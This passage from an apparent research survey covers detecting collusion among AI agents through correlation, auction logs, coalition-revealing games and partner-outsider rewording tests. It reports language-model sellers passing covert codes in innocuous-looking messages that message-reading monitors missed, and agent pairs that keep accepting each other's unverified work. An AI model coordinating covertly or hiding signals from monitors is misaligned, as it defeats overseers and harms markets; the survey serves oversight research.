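The effective number measures how much averaging the agents' answers would help. It doesn't measure contact or influence between them, and part of the correlation arises because some questions are harder than others. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that copies of one language model playing the card game Hanabi failed together far more often than independent agents would. However, a statistical model that used only each situation's difficulty and each language model's accuracy accounted for most of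 this association. It predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as independence would.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated the shared part of the error from the rest by asking each model the same questions hundreds of times. The questions required rough numerical estimates, and 15 models gave 2.51 million answers. Across all questions, the error correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between two answers from different models. After they subtracted the model's average error on each question in that run, the correlation between answers from the same model was between −0.01 and +0.03.

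In other words, the copies were conditionally independent given the question. This is the earlier hidden-signal example, x_i = s + e_i, where s is the model's typical response to a question and e_i is the randomness in one copy's answer. In a joint action log, each round happens only once, so an investigator can't average over repeated answers to find s. The model's typical response to that round's information therefore stays in both agents' residuals unless the regression captures it.

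Anything that makes a model's answers more random should therefore weaken the correlation. The usual way to do this is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model depart from its most likely next word more often. Begin and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation between copies of Llama from 0.85 to 0.54, with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell from 71% to 62%.

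Training can instead raise the correlation between copies of a model. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, which can narrow the range of answers it gives. This step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller of two versions of the Tulu 3 model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. In another test, giving each agent a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

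The correlation between agents also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found much stronger correlations on TruthfulQA and a trivia test than on three benchmarks of reasoning and mathematics, so the figure of 0.68 may be near the high end. But correlations can also be high on practical work. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three different models decided how prediction markets should resolve, and their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69.

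### Sixty agents bidding on the same orders

How agents answer questions is a poor guide to how they behave in an auction. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested language-model agents as bidders. They deployed each of 20 models from 19 developers with three different prompts, making 60 agents. The agents bid on the same series of artificial orders in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The auction ran for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures, and the agents never communicated.

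Each order had six features: size, volatility, urgency, complexity, the number of competing bidders and the quoted spread. Following Bajari and Ye, Xu and colleagues regressed each agent's bids on these features and correlated the residuals. They did this for three hypothetical auditors with different levels of knowledge. The strictest auditor also tested its predictions on rounds it hadn't used to fit the regression, so overfitting couldn't create false correlations.

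The 60 agents form 60 same-model pairs and 1,710 pairs of different models. At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlations were:

| Auditor's regression | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line effects of size and volatility | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| Straight-line effects of all six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| All six features, their squares and their products | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

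Better information removed all of the correlation between different models and about half of the correlation between copies of the same model. The remaining correlation between copies averaged 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.078, calculated by treating each developer, rather than each pair, as an independent observation. The figures for individual developers ranged from −0.05 to +0.17.

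Under the strictest auditor, the effect disappeared at higher temperatures:

| Temperature | Same-model correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 |

Shuffling the temperature labels within each developer gave a p-value of 0.002, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. But the interval excludes zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3, so the evidence that copies of a model are still linked after a thorough adjustment depends heavily on those runs. The models were fairly old or small, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

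A correlation of 0.053 is too small for pairwise tests to detect in most logs. With 20 agents and 500 rounds, the Bonferroni threshold for these tests was about 0.16. The tests would need roughly 4,700 rounds to detect a same-model pair with this correlation half the time. Xu and colleagues could detect the effect with 200 rounds because they knew which agents shared a model and could average over 60 such pairs.

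Even this small link may come from the auditor's formula. The strictest auditor saw every feature that the agents saw, and separate runs of a model should make their random choices independently. Two copies' bids should therefore be independent given the exact order, as the answers were in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment. The leftover correlation would come from a shared bidding pattern that squares and products can't describe, such as a sudden jump in bids above a certain order size. A more flexible formula and a longer log could in principle remove the link, but this would be much harder if the agents read news articles instead of six numbers.

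### Why forecasts and bids give different results

Different models had highly correlated errors in Spiro's forecasts but virtually uncorrelated residuals in the bidding experiment. Xu and colleagues explain that competent models' forecasts are correlated because they all approach the correct answer, whereas a bid has no correct answer and depends more on each model's own strategy.

This is plausible, but the two studies also measured different things. The errors Spiro compared all include the same outcome, which by itself creates a high correlation. Xu and colleagues removed each agent's response to the order before comparing bids, while Spiro did not adjust for the content of the questions. A fairer comparison would remove the response to public information in both studies.

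Real bidding often involves some forecasting. An agent bidding for advertising space has to estimate how many visitors will come, and an agent bidding for shares has to estimate what they will be worth. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites research in which eight language models' predictions of share prices moved together. It also cites a study in which language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together. Different models might therefore produce correlated bids in an auction where the main difficulty is estimating the item's value.

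Agents that share a model are not necessarily better at keeping prices high. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found about the same average level of collusion in markets with different models as in markets with copies of one model. Mixing models changed which seller set the price and which one collected most of the profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that some differences between agents weakened collusion, but a difference in model size alone did not. In one example, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

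### Background dependence in an Ethereum auction

Xu and colleagues also estimated background dependence in a real auction on Ethereum, a blockchain that regularly adds new blocks of transactions. Firms called builders assemble candidate blocks and bid to have theirs chosen, and the participant who proposes the block receives the winning bid. The bids are public, and each builder has a persistent identity. The data covered 24 days and included 77,684 bids from 39 bidders.

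An authority may want to flag no more than 5% of innocent pairs. If innocent bidders were independent, a correlation of about 0.026 in a log of 20,000 rounds would stand out from chance, even after correcting for the number of pairs. But 5% of the pairs that shared at least 1,000 rounds had residual correlations above 0.91. Most of these pairs were probably not conspiring, since many operators lawfully run several bidding identities.

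Removing the pairs known to share an operator lowered the threshold to 0.81. Xu and colleagues then removed pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same time, which they assumed shared infrastructure, and the threshold fell to 0.50. If some of those pairs were real competitors, 0.50 is too low. Even so, 0.50 is about 20 times the threshold that chance alone would require, and 0.81 is about 32 times that threshold.

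They describe three remedies that failed:

1. **Identity matching.** The labels that connect bidders to operators covered only 9 of the 39 bidders in the 24-day data, so many related pairs probably remained. The paper also gives two different results for this step. One passage has the threshold falling to 0.81, while another has it falling only from 0.916 to 0.905. It doesn't explain the difference, which may come from using different samples.
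2. **Factor adjustment.** Removing the five largest principal components, which contained 86% of the variance, only reduced the 95th percentile of the correlations to 0.825. It also raised the level that chance would produce from 0.11 to 0.23. As the example of C and D showed, this kind of adjustment is badly suited to a source that only two or three identities share.
3. **More data.** Among the 55 pairs with at least 3,000 rounds in common, going from 100 rounds to 3,000 reduced the chance level from 0.15 to 0.03. The observed 95th percentile fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. A longer log measures each correlation more accurately, but it doesn't make related bidders less related.

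The range of 0.50 to 0.81 is therefore an estimate of background dependence, and it may be too high. With so few labels, the pairs assumed to be innocent could include accounts that share an undiscovered operator, or real conspirators. Either would raise the threshold and make other conspirators harder to detect.

A high threshold can allow costly collusion. If two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3 when they bid independently but only 1/2 when they always bid the same. A group can therefore reduce the seller's revenue by bidding alike, even if no member changes how often it bids each amount. Xu and colleagues estimate that five colluding builders would cost the sellers 4.6% of their revenue at a correlation of 0.50, and 10.6% at 0.905, which is close to the level before any related pairs were removed.

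The five pairs of identities that looked most like they were colluding each belonged to a single operator. Their correlations were as high as 0.992, and the identities in each pair almost never outbid each other for the leading position. Any screen based on correlation would flag these pairs first.

### Counting decision-makers

Since correlation couldn't distinguish collusion from common ownership, Xu and colleagues propose measuring how many independent decision-makers the market contains. Two accounts run by one operator make a market less competitive than its list of bidders suggests, and so do two firms that secretly coordinate. An authority can therefore measure the loss of competition without first proving an agreement.

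They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. It equals 1 when one bidder has the whole market and 1/n when n bidders have equal shares. Its inverse is therefore the number of equal-sized bidders that would give the same concentration. Here, a bidder's share is how often it had the leading bid on a single day, because the data didn't show which blocks were finally used.

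| What counts as one bidder | Number of bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal-sized bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Each known operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Each operator, plus groups with correlated bids | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

Grouping identities by operator raised the index by 247.5%, and adding the groups with correlated bids brought the increase to 324.5%. An authority that counted each identity as a separate competitor would greatly overestimate the competition in this market.

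Correlation was fairly good at finding accounts with the same operator. A randomly chosen same-operator pair had a higher correlation than a randomly chosen other pair about 95% of the time. But the test had only 24 same-operator pairs from six operators, and the confidence interval was 75% to 99%.

Correlations are much less reliable for grouping bidders when there are no operator labels. The increase in the Herfindahl index then ranged from 42% to 143%, depending on the settings. At one threshold, the method split one operator's five identities across groups and merged two other operators that together had 17.5% of the leading bids.

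The labels covered only 24 of the 48 builders on the day used for this test. One of the two sets of labels identifies builders through the blocks they win, so it can't include a builder that never won. Using more days of data made the coverage worse, because the longer data set sampled fewer auctions and rarely included the winning block.

Research on combining agents' reports also suggests that similarity is a poor substitute for records of origin. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) asked a language model to report repeatedly on the same piece of evidence, then combined the reports as if they were independent. The resulting confidence interval contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% with 32 reports. Bara also tested a method that uses similarity to identify duplicate reports. Changing how the reports were presented altered the method's count of sources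 by about 1.4 on average, while changing the true number of sources fourfold altered it by only 0.04.

It would be just as misleading to count every copy of a language model as the same decision-maker. For two agents with a correlation of r, the effective number is 2/(1 + r):

| Pair | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, bidding at temperature 0.3 | 0.053 | 1.90 |
| Different models, answering TruthfulQA | 0.40 | 1.43 |
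| Same model, answering TruthfulQA | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| Same operator, bidding on Ethereum (median) | 0.906 | 1.05 |

The bidding figures are based on residuals and the TruthfulQA figures on errors, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, two copies of a model that answer the same factual question are barely better than one, while two copies that bid under different prompts behave almost like separate bidders. If the same person owns both operators, that person may still control both copies.

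Ethereum's block builders don't run language models, and Xu and colleagues say they connect the two halves of their study by argument rather than measurement. The threshold of 0.50 to 0.81 may therefore be far too high for a platform of language-model agents. If 20 agents ran on 20 different models and bid as they did in the experiment, their background dependence would be close to zero, and a longer log would make a screen more sensitive. If some of them shared a model, a log of 5,000 rounds might also flag innocent same-model pairs, so the platform should record which model each agent runs on.

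## When only totals, final decisions or one agent's record are visible

Every method described so far requires a record of what each agent did in each round, but many organisations keep or release less. An exchange may publish only the day's total, a committee only its decision, and a firm only its own agent's history. Some of these reduced records only make the estimates less precise, while others make the investigator's question impossible to answer.

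### Ten agents and one total

Suppose ten agents' actions are jointly normal, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the record contains only their total in each round. The total is also normal, and its variance is

Var(total) = (sum of the 10 variances) + 2 × (sum of the 45 covariances)

If ten agents' actions each have variance 1 and the agents are independent, the variance of their total is 10. If C and D always act identically and the other eight are independent, it is 10 + 2 × 1 = 12. If each of the 45 pairs has a correlation of 1/45, it is 10 + 2 × 45 × 1/45, which is also 12, so the variance of the total can't distinguish these last two cases.

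Every possible series of totals is therefore exactly as likely when two agents act in lockstep as when every pair of agents has a correlation of 0.02, which nobody would investigate. More rounds only give a more precise estimate of the total's variance, which is 12 in both cases.

A ring can also leave the variance of the total unchanged. If A and B always do the opposite of each other while C and D act identically, the two covariances cancel and the variance is 10, as it would be for ten independent agents. An analyst who doesn't know the individual variances can infer even less from the total, because ten independent agents with a variance of 1.2 each also produce a total variance of 12.

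*Exact and Stable Covariance Estimation from Quadratic Sampling via Convex Programming* (Chen, Chi and Goldsmith, 2013) treats the variance of a weighted total as one equation in the entries of the covariance matrix. For ten agents, that matrix has 55 unknowns, and the record of totals gives only one equation.

### A majority vote among five agents

A group's final decision contains even less information. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) studies groups of language-model agents that vote between two options while a hidden subset colludes. Suppose such a group has five agents and decides by majority, and the record shows only which option won. Five votes can combine in 32 ways, so their joint distribution has 31 free probabilities, but the record determines only one number, the share of decisions won by the first option.

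| How the agents vote | "Yes" decisions | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Three share one coin toss, and the other two toss their own | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All five share one coin toss | 1/2 | All |

In the second row, three of the five agents control every decision, yet the record of decisions looks the same as it would if all five voted independently.

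Colluders with a fixed goal can make an option look merely popular. If two of five agents always vote "yes" by agreement and the other three toss coins, "yes" wins a majority 7/8 of the time. It wins just as often if all five vote independently, each choosing "yes" about 73% of the time.

Recording the tally as well would distinguish the three rows of the table, because they differ in how often the vote is unanimous. It would not identify the three agents that vote together. If the trio sharing the coin toss were redrawn at random each round, the tallies would have the same distribution, but every pair of agents would have a correlation of 0.3.

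### Winning bids without the losing ones

Auction records often omit the losing bids. Suppose two bidders independently bid uniformly random amounts between 0 and 1. For any m between 0 and 1, the winning bid is below m only if both bids are, which happens with probability m². Now suppose two other bidders always bid the same amount, which is below m with probability m². The winning bids have the same distribution in both cases, even though the first two bidders are independent and the other two are perfectly correlated.

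Athey and Haile (2001), in *Identification of Standard Auction Models*, prove a general version of this result for sealed auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. In such an auction, each competitive bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. If even one bid is missing, the record can't determine the joint distribution of those values, because moving probability between combinations of bids that differ only in the missing one leaves the distribution of the recorded bids unchanged. This extends older results showing that when a system stops at its first component failure, the failure times alone don't determine the joint distribution of the components' lifetimes.

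The price alone is enough if the analyst assumes that bidders are independent and alike, but independence is what the investigator wants to test. Athey and Haile point out that the assumption can be tested when the number of bidders varies. Suppose the price in two-bidder auctions is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If bidders are independent and alike, the price in three-bidder auctions should be below 0.5 about 21% of the time. If all bidders in an auction always bid the same amount as each other, it will be below 0.5 half the time. Prices can also fail this test because some bidders value the item more than others, so a failure does not prove that the bids are dependent.

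### Sums over time

Adding up each agent's actions over a week or a month keeps the agents separate but hides when each one acted within that period. As an earlier example showed, weekly averages can hide which of two agents is copying the other. Breitung and Swanson (2001) show in *Temporal Aggregation and Causality in Multiple Time Series Models* that, for stable series, the correlation between one period's sums and the next period's shrinks towards zero as the period grows longer. The delayed reactions then show up as correlation within the same period.

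This can create a link between agents that never react to each other. Suppose A responds to the previous bids of B and C with weights a and b, while B and C ignore everyone. A lagged regression on the daily log correctly finds an arrow from B to A and another from C to A. In sums over long periods, B and C have a partial correlation given A of

−ab / √[(1 + a²)(1 + b²)]

With both weights equal to 1, this is −0.5. The paper's formula, −ab/(a² + b² + 1), is actually the partial covariance, but it is zero in the same cases. The same false link appeared earlier when D blended B's and C's bids, but here summing has removed the timing that would have exposed it.

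Breitung and Swanson also prove that, in linear models with long periods and no missing causes, two agents that don't influence each other get no false link if at least one of them influences nobody else. In a chain from A to B to C, for example, sparse regression on the sums can recover the links but not their directions. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) similarly recommends analysing such sums with methods designed for simultaneous data. The required period length depends on how much the agents drift. When each series depended strongly on its own past, with a coefficient of 0.8, Breitung and Swanson's simulations approached the predicted results very slowly and needed periods as long as 500 rounds.

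With shorter periods, a one-way influence can appear to go both ways. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) attributes this result to Tiao and Wei (1976). Suppose C's bids on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.8, and D copies each of C's bids one day late. If an analyst predicts C's next two-day total from both agents' latest totals, D's total gets a weight of −0.38, although C never responds to D. D's total for Monday and Tuesday is the sum of C's bids on Sunday and Monday, so the difference between C's total and D's is C's Tuesday bid minus its Sunday bid. That difference helps predict C's next total.

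Nonlinear reactions to a third agent can also make two agents look directly dependent when only totals are visible. Suppose B bids low, medium or high, coded −1, 0 and 1, and A and C both bid high when B bids either extreme and low when B bids medium. Once B's bid is known, A's bid adds no information about C's. But if B's two-day total is 0, B may have bid medium twice, in which case A and C both bid low twice, or low once and high once, in which case they both bid high twice. So even when we know B's total, we can still work out C's total from A's.

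*On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (Luo, Sun and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for measurements that pool many cells. It proves that pooling is guaranteed to preserve conditional independence only if the relationships are linear and the pooling is a sum or an average, rather than a median, maximum or minimum. The problem doesn't arise in the example if B has only two possible bids, because B's total then determines how often it made each one.

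Recording only the highest bid in each interval also hides delays. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) describes two series that react to each other after one second. In a record of two-second maximums, both reactions can fall in the same entry and look simultaneous. Software can have the same effect unintentionally. *seq2cause* (2026) notes that events often appear simultaneous because their time stamps were rounded or they were processed in batches.

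Keeping only every seventh day's bids is safer in one respect than adding up the week's bids. *Does Systematic Sampling Preserve Granger Causality* (Rajaguru, O'Neill and Abeysinghe, 2018) cites earlier findings that this kind of sampling preserves the direction of influence between series whose behaviour is stable over time. The paper also shows that sampling can create a false appearance of two-way influence between unstable series, which could include the bids of agents that are still learning. Sampling can also miss a quick reaction entirely, as in the earlier log that kept only every second day.

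Some tests are less sensitive to summing. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) simulated one-way influence and found that two variants of the Granger test detected no false influences after the data were averaged over time. The first variant subtracts the apparent influence in one direction from that in the other. The second also compares this difference with the one obtained from the same data in reverse order. But tests based on this difference are poorly suited to tacit coordination, because both agents may respond equally strongly to each other.

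### One agent's history

A regulator that audits one firm at a time may miss a conspiracy even if it has every bid the firm's agent made, with exact times. Xu and colleagues prove this for conduct that changes only the dependence between agents and leaves each agent's behaviour, viewed alone, exactly as it would be under competition.

Suppose a test uses only one agent's history and wrongly rejects competition 5% of the time when the agents are independent. If that history has the same distribution under collusion, the test also rejects competition 5% of the time when the agents collude. More data can't raise this rate, however strongly the agents depend on one another.

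The seller receives the higher bid but can still lose money, as in the earlier example of two agents with random bids between 0 and 1. The table also includes the case in which their bids are always opposite.

| How the bids are related | Each agent's average bid | Average highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Independent | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite (x and 1 − x) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If the two bids are identical, the highest bid is the shared bid. If they are independent, they divide the range into three parts of equal average length, so the higher bid averages 2/3. If they are opposite, the higher bid is always between 1/2 and 1. An auditor with only one agent's history would see the same range and average in all three cases.

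If each bidder's own distribution of bids stays the same, the seller earns the most when one bids high whenever the other bids low, so taking turns to bid high does not help colluders. C and D in the eight-round log never both bid low, so by this measure the site lost no money compared with independent bidding. Bid rotation is usually profitable because the chosen winner can bid less than it would under competition. That changes the winner's own distribution of bids, so the result no longer applies.

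Xu and colleagues checked the result in simulations with up to 20,000 rounds. A set of six single-agent tests, with a Bonferroni correction, rejected competition only 2% of the time even when the colluders' unexplained bids were perfectly dependent. A pairwise test on the same data detected the collusion every time.

The result depends on several conditions:

- Each agent's whole sequence of bids must look competitive, as well as its average and spread. This requires whatever the agents share to be independent from one round to the next. When the researchers used a shared signal with a persistence of 0.5, each agent's unexplained bids had a correlation of 0.40 with those of the previous round, which a single-agent test can detect. An honest agent can also drift, so such a correlation does not establish that a shared signal exists.
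- The test must read only one agent's record. Comparing two agents' bids round by round is enough to escape the result, as are screens that use all the bids in a tender.
- A loss to the seller is not always a gain to the colluders. Suppose the two agents in the table value the item at 1 and face an outsider that always bids 0.9. Changing from independent to identical bids reduces their combined expected profit from 0.0093 to 0.0050, because they win less often.

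The proof also does not show how common such conduct is. It does not cover a cartel that changes its members' prices, as the Ticino road builders' cartel did.

Xu and colleagues make a narrower claim about regret audits, which check whether a seller could have earned more by systematically replacing its prices or bids. Agents whose bids depend on one another through something they share have regret, because each could profit by responding to it differently. But honest agents that bid with some random error have regret too. In the simulations, dependence never raised regret above the level of the honest agents and usually lowered it, since a bid that is too high by chance is less of a mistake when the rival's bid is also high. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest agents would therefore also pass the colluding ones.

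They have no general proof of this, and they assume that the unexplained part of honest bids is random error. In Bajari and Ye's model, that part instead reflects each firm's private costs, and an honest firm's bid is already its best choice. An auditor who could account for those costs would find no regret among honest firms, so a lower threshold might catch the colluders.

### Recovering pairs from several totals

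A single total can't identify a linked pair, but totals over different groups of agents can. Suppose the same ten agents sometimes take part without C, sometimes without D and sometimes without either. Then

Cov(C, D) = ½ × [Var(all ten) − Var(without C) − Var(without D) + Var(without both)]

This follows from the formula for the variance of a sum. The variances of C, D and the other eight cancel, as do the covariances between the eight and C or D. Only 2 × Cov(C, D) remains inside the brackets. The two cases that gave the same total of variance 12 now give different results:

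| | Only C and D linked | Every pair slightly linked |
|---|---|---|
| Variance with all ten | 12 | 12 |
| Without C | 9 | 10.6 |
| Without D | 9 | 10.6 |
| Without both | 8 | 9.24 |
| Covariance of C and D | 1 | 0.02 |

The estimate loses much of its precision because the other eight agents add noise to every total. If each of the four variances comes from 500 separate rounds, the estimated covariance has a standard error of about 0.61 when only C and D are linked, so even the covariance of a perfectly correlated pair would be less than two standard errors from zero. Smaller groups give much more precise estimates. With 500 rounds each of C alone, D alone and the two together, the standard error falls to about 0.13.

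Recovering all 55 variances and covariances for ten agents requires totals from at least 55 different groups, such as the ten single agents and the 45 pairs. Fewer measurements can suffice if most covariances are zero or if a few shared sources explain them. Chen and colleagues recover covariance matrices with this kind of structure from a single weighted total per round, with weights that change between rounds. The recorder stores only the average squared total for each set of weights, so it doesn't need to keep the individual actions.

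Dasarathy, Shah and colleagues (2013), in *Sketching Sparse Matrices*, instead record several totals in every round, each over a random subset. The number of totals they need is at most a constant times

√(dp) × ln p

where p is the number of agents and d is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of the covariance matrix. If each agent is correlated with at most one other, d is 2. For 20 agents the formula gives 19 before multiplying by the unknown constant, so the platform might as well record each agent separately. For 10,000 agents it gives about 1,300, which could be a real saving. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the exact covariances between the totals, so it does not give the number of rounds.

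All these calculations require the remaining agents to behave the same way whoever else takes part. Athey and Haile state the same condition for auctions in which the number of bidders varies. It applies to the bidders' joint distribution as well as each bidder's own. Colluders that take turns staying out would violate the condition, as would honest agents that bid more aggressively against more rivals. A platform can avoid the problem by letting everyone take part and then computing totals over random subsets of their bids.

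Changing which agents are on a panel doesn't always make its final decisions show who depends on whom. In the voting table, "yes" wins half the time in any panel with an odd number of these agents, whether or not some of them vote together. A panel of two that approves only when both vote "yes" would be more informative, because two independent agents would approve a quarter of the time and two that vote alike would approve half the time.

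Athey and Haile show that when only the highest bid in an auction is visible, bidders' individual circumstances can make up for the missing bids. The highest bid is below a given amount only if every bid is, so its distribution gives the probability that all the bids are below that amount. If each agent's bid shifts with its own published budget, the analyst can observe this probability at many combinations of bids and piece together their joint distribution. But the budgets must vary very widely and be unrelated to the hidden part of the bids, and each must affect only its own agent's bid. Collusion could easily break the last condition, since C might change its bid when its partner D's budget falls.

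### Fields the log must keep

| Field | What the investigator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's action, including losing bids and minority votes | Tell a linked pair from slight dependence among all the agents |
| A round number common to all agents' records | Compare what two agents did in the same round |
| A list of who took part, with absence distinct from a low bid or a "no" | Use changes in the group to estimate covariances |
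| The time of each action, more finely than agents can react | Tell a reaction from a simultaneous move |
| The information each agent had when it acted | Remove responses to public news, or rule out a reaction to a bid that the agent couldn't see |

Auditors can easily overlook the need for a common round number. If two firms each hand over a complete history of their agent's bids, but without round numbers or times, the auditor has two single-agent records and can't pair the entries. A platform that must keep individual bids confidential could publish the covariance of each pair of agents' residuals, or totals over many random subsets of agents. Either would reveal far more about dependence than one grand total.

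## Experiments on the agents and access to their internal states

In the earlier example of the delayed traffic bulletin, B matched A's previous bid 82% of the time, and no one could tell from any log whether B was copying A or following the bulletin a day late.

The site could tell these explanations apart by choosing A's bids itself. Suppose it sets A's bid by coin toss on 20 mornings without telling B. If B copies A, it will match A's previous bid about 82% of the time. If B follows the bulletin, it will match only about half the time. An agent that copies A would reach 15 or more matches about 86% of the time, and an agent that ignores A would do so about 2% of the time. Twenty mornings are therefore usually enough to distinguish the explanations, which no amount of passive data could do. The private channel in *Colosseum* and the changes of sampling temperature in the bidding experiment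 were also interventions of this kind.

### Games that reveal who shares a payoff

The coin toss shows whether B reacts to A, but not whether the two agents have a common interest. Xu, Ling and Fang (2024), in *Learning Coalition Structures with Games*, test for a common interest by designing games that partners and strangers play differently. They assume that the members of a coalition act as one player, which tries to maximise their total payoff. Their basic game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, with C's payoff listed first:

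| | D cooperates | D defects |
|---|---|---|
| C cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| C defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The platform proposes that both agents defect, then checks whether either deviates. If C and D are strangers, neither deviates, because an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. If they are partners, both switch to cooperating, because that raises their total payoff from 2 to 6.

Testing every pair of 20 agents this way would take 190 games. The platform can use fewer by having C play a separate dilemma with each of several agents in the same round and adding up the payoffs. Someone will then depart from the proposal exactly when C has a partner among those agents. One game with all 19 others shows whether C has a partner. If so, the platform can find one in up to five more games by repeatedly halving the group. Repeating the search until every coalition is complete takes at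 most n log₂ n + 3n games for n agents. That is 146 games for 20 agents and about 13,000 for 1,000 agents, for which testing every pair would take 499,500.

No method could do much better with yes-or-no results. Twenty agents can form coalitions in about 5.2 × 10¹³ ways, and each result can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so any method needs at least 46 games in the worst case. As the number of agents grows, this minimum also approaches n log₂ n.

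Real platforms can seldom invent payoffs, so the paper adapts the method to auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays either the second-highest bid or a minimum price set for that bidder, whichever is higher. Suppose C values an item at 10 and the next-highest value is 7. The platform sets C's minimum price at 10 and D's at 7. If C bids honestly, it pays 10 and gains nothing. If D is its partner, D can bid 10 while C bids 7. D then wins, pays 7 and passes the item to C, for a joint gain of 3. When the number of agents, n, is large, finding all the coalitions takes about 4.16 n log₂ n auctions. The platform must also know what the item is worth to each bidder, which is a strong assumption.

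Observing which agents depart from the proposal makes the search much faster. Xu, Feng and Fang (2024), in *Deviate or Not*, use a game in which one agent can pay 1 to give another agent 2. A stranger refuses, but a partner accepts because the coalition gains 1. Each agent receives several such offers at once, and the platform sees only whether it accepts any of them. Suppose A secretly works with D, and B with C:

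| Round | B can help | C can help | D can help | Who accepts an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B | A, B, C | C and D |
| 2 | Nobody | A | A | D |

Round 2 shows that D's partner is A. C refused to help A, so it must have accepted in round 1 to help B. Because the searches run in parallel, the method needs at most log₂ n + 2 rounds, or six for 20 agents. Any method limited to this kind of observation would need at least three rounds. If the platform could also see which offers each agent accepted, one round would be enough. In auctions, the search takes about 17 rounds for 20 agents if no coalition has more than two members.

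These bounds depend on colluders sharing payoffs. Two bidders that take turns winning but keep their own profits might refuse to pay for each other. Colluders that recognise a strange offer as a test can also refuse it. If C and D accept, they could be cartel members or two accounts with one owner, since both kinds of pair have a joint payoff.

### Replacing the partner with an outsider

Agents may also coordinate through messages that look innocent. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) tests for this by rewording a message while keeping its meaning. If the wording carries a secret code, the intended partner should react to the change but an outsider should not.

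The experiment used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the markets with a code, one seller's messages were short remarks about the market. A remark starting with S told its partner to hold its price, and one starting with L told it to lower it. The test then worked as follows:

1. Take a prompt that the partner received during the market, including the seller's message.
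2. Run it many times with the original message and many times with a reworded one, and record whether the partner raises, holds or lowers its price, or withdraws its offer.
3. Do the same with an outsider, which is a fresh copy of the same model. It gets the partner's role and the public history, but not the partner's private instructions or notes.
4. Subtract the outsider's reaction from the partner's.

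A reaction is the total variation distance between an agent's choice probabilities before and after the rewording, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the partner holds its price 90% of the time and lowers it 10% of the time after the original message, but holds it 30% of the time and lowers it 70% of the time after the reworded one. The distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider's choices don't change, its reaction is 0, so the gap between the two reactions is also 0.6. Replies vary even when the message stays the same, so Denamganaï subtracts the distance that this randomness alone would create.

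| Market | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code, with a stated intention that agrees with it | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code, with a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

Monitors that read only the messages did much worse. One read just the first seller's messages and found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. Another read every seller's messages and flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion, because honest sellers talked openly about minimum prices. It flagged only six of the ten markets that had a code and no stated intention.

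The conditions favoured the test, since a script wrote the first seller's messages and Denamganaï chose a code based on first letters because rewording destroys it. If the code were in the choice of topic, rewording would leave it intact and the gap would be zero. The test also can't detect sellers that collude through a joint reward alone. A large gap shows that the partner responds to wording in a way that the outsider doesn't, but the wording could in principle be a harmless shorthand between colleagues.

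### Removing the reward, the partner or the memory

Experiments can also show why two agents keep colluding once they have started. Cahyono studied this with the pairs that accepted each other's unverified work. As soon as both agents in a pair had accepted in two episodes, he saved their history. He then resumed from that history several times, changing one condition each time.

He used 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

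| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
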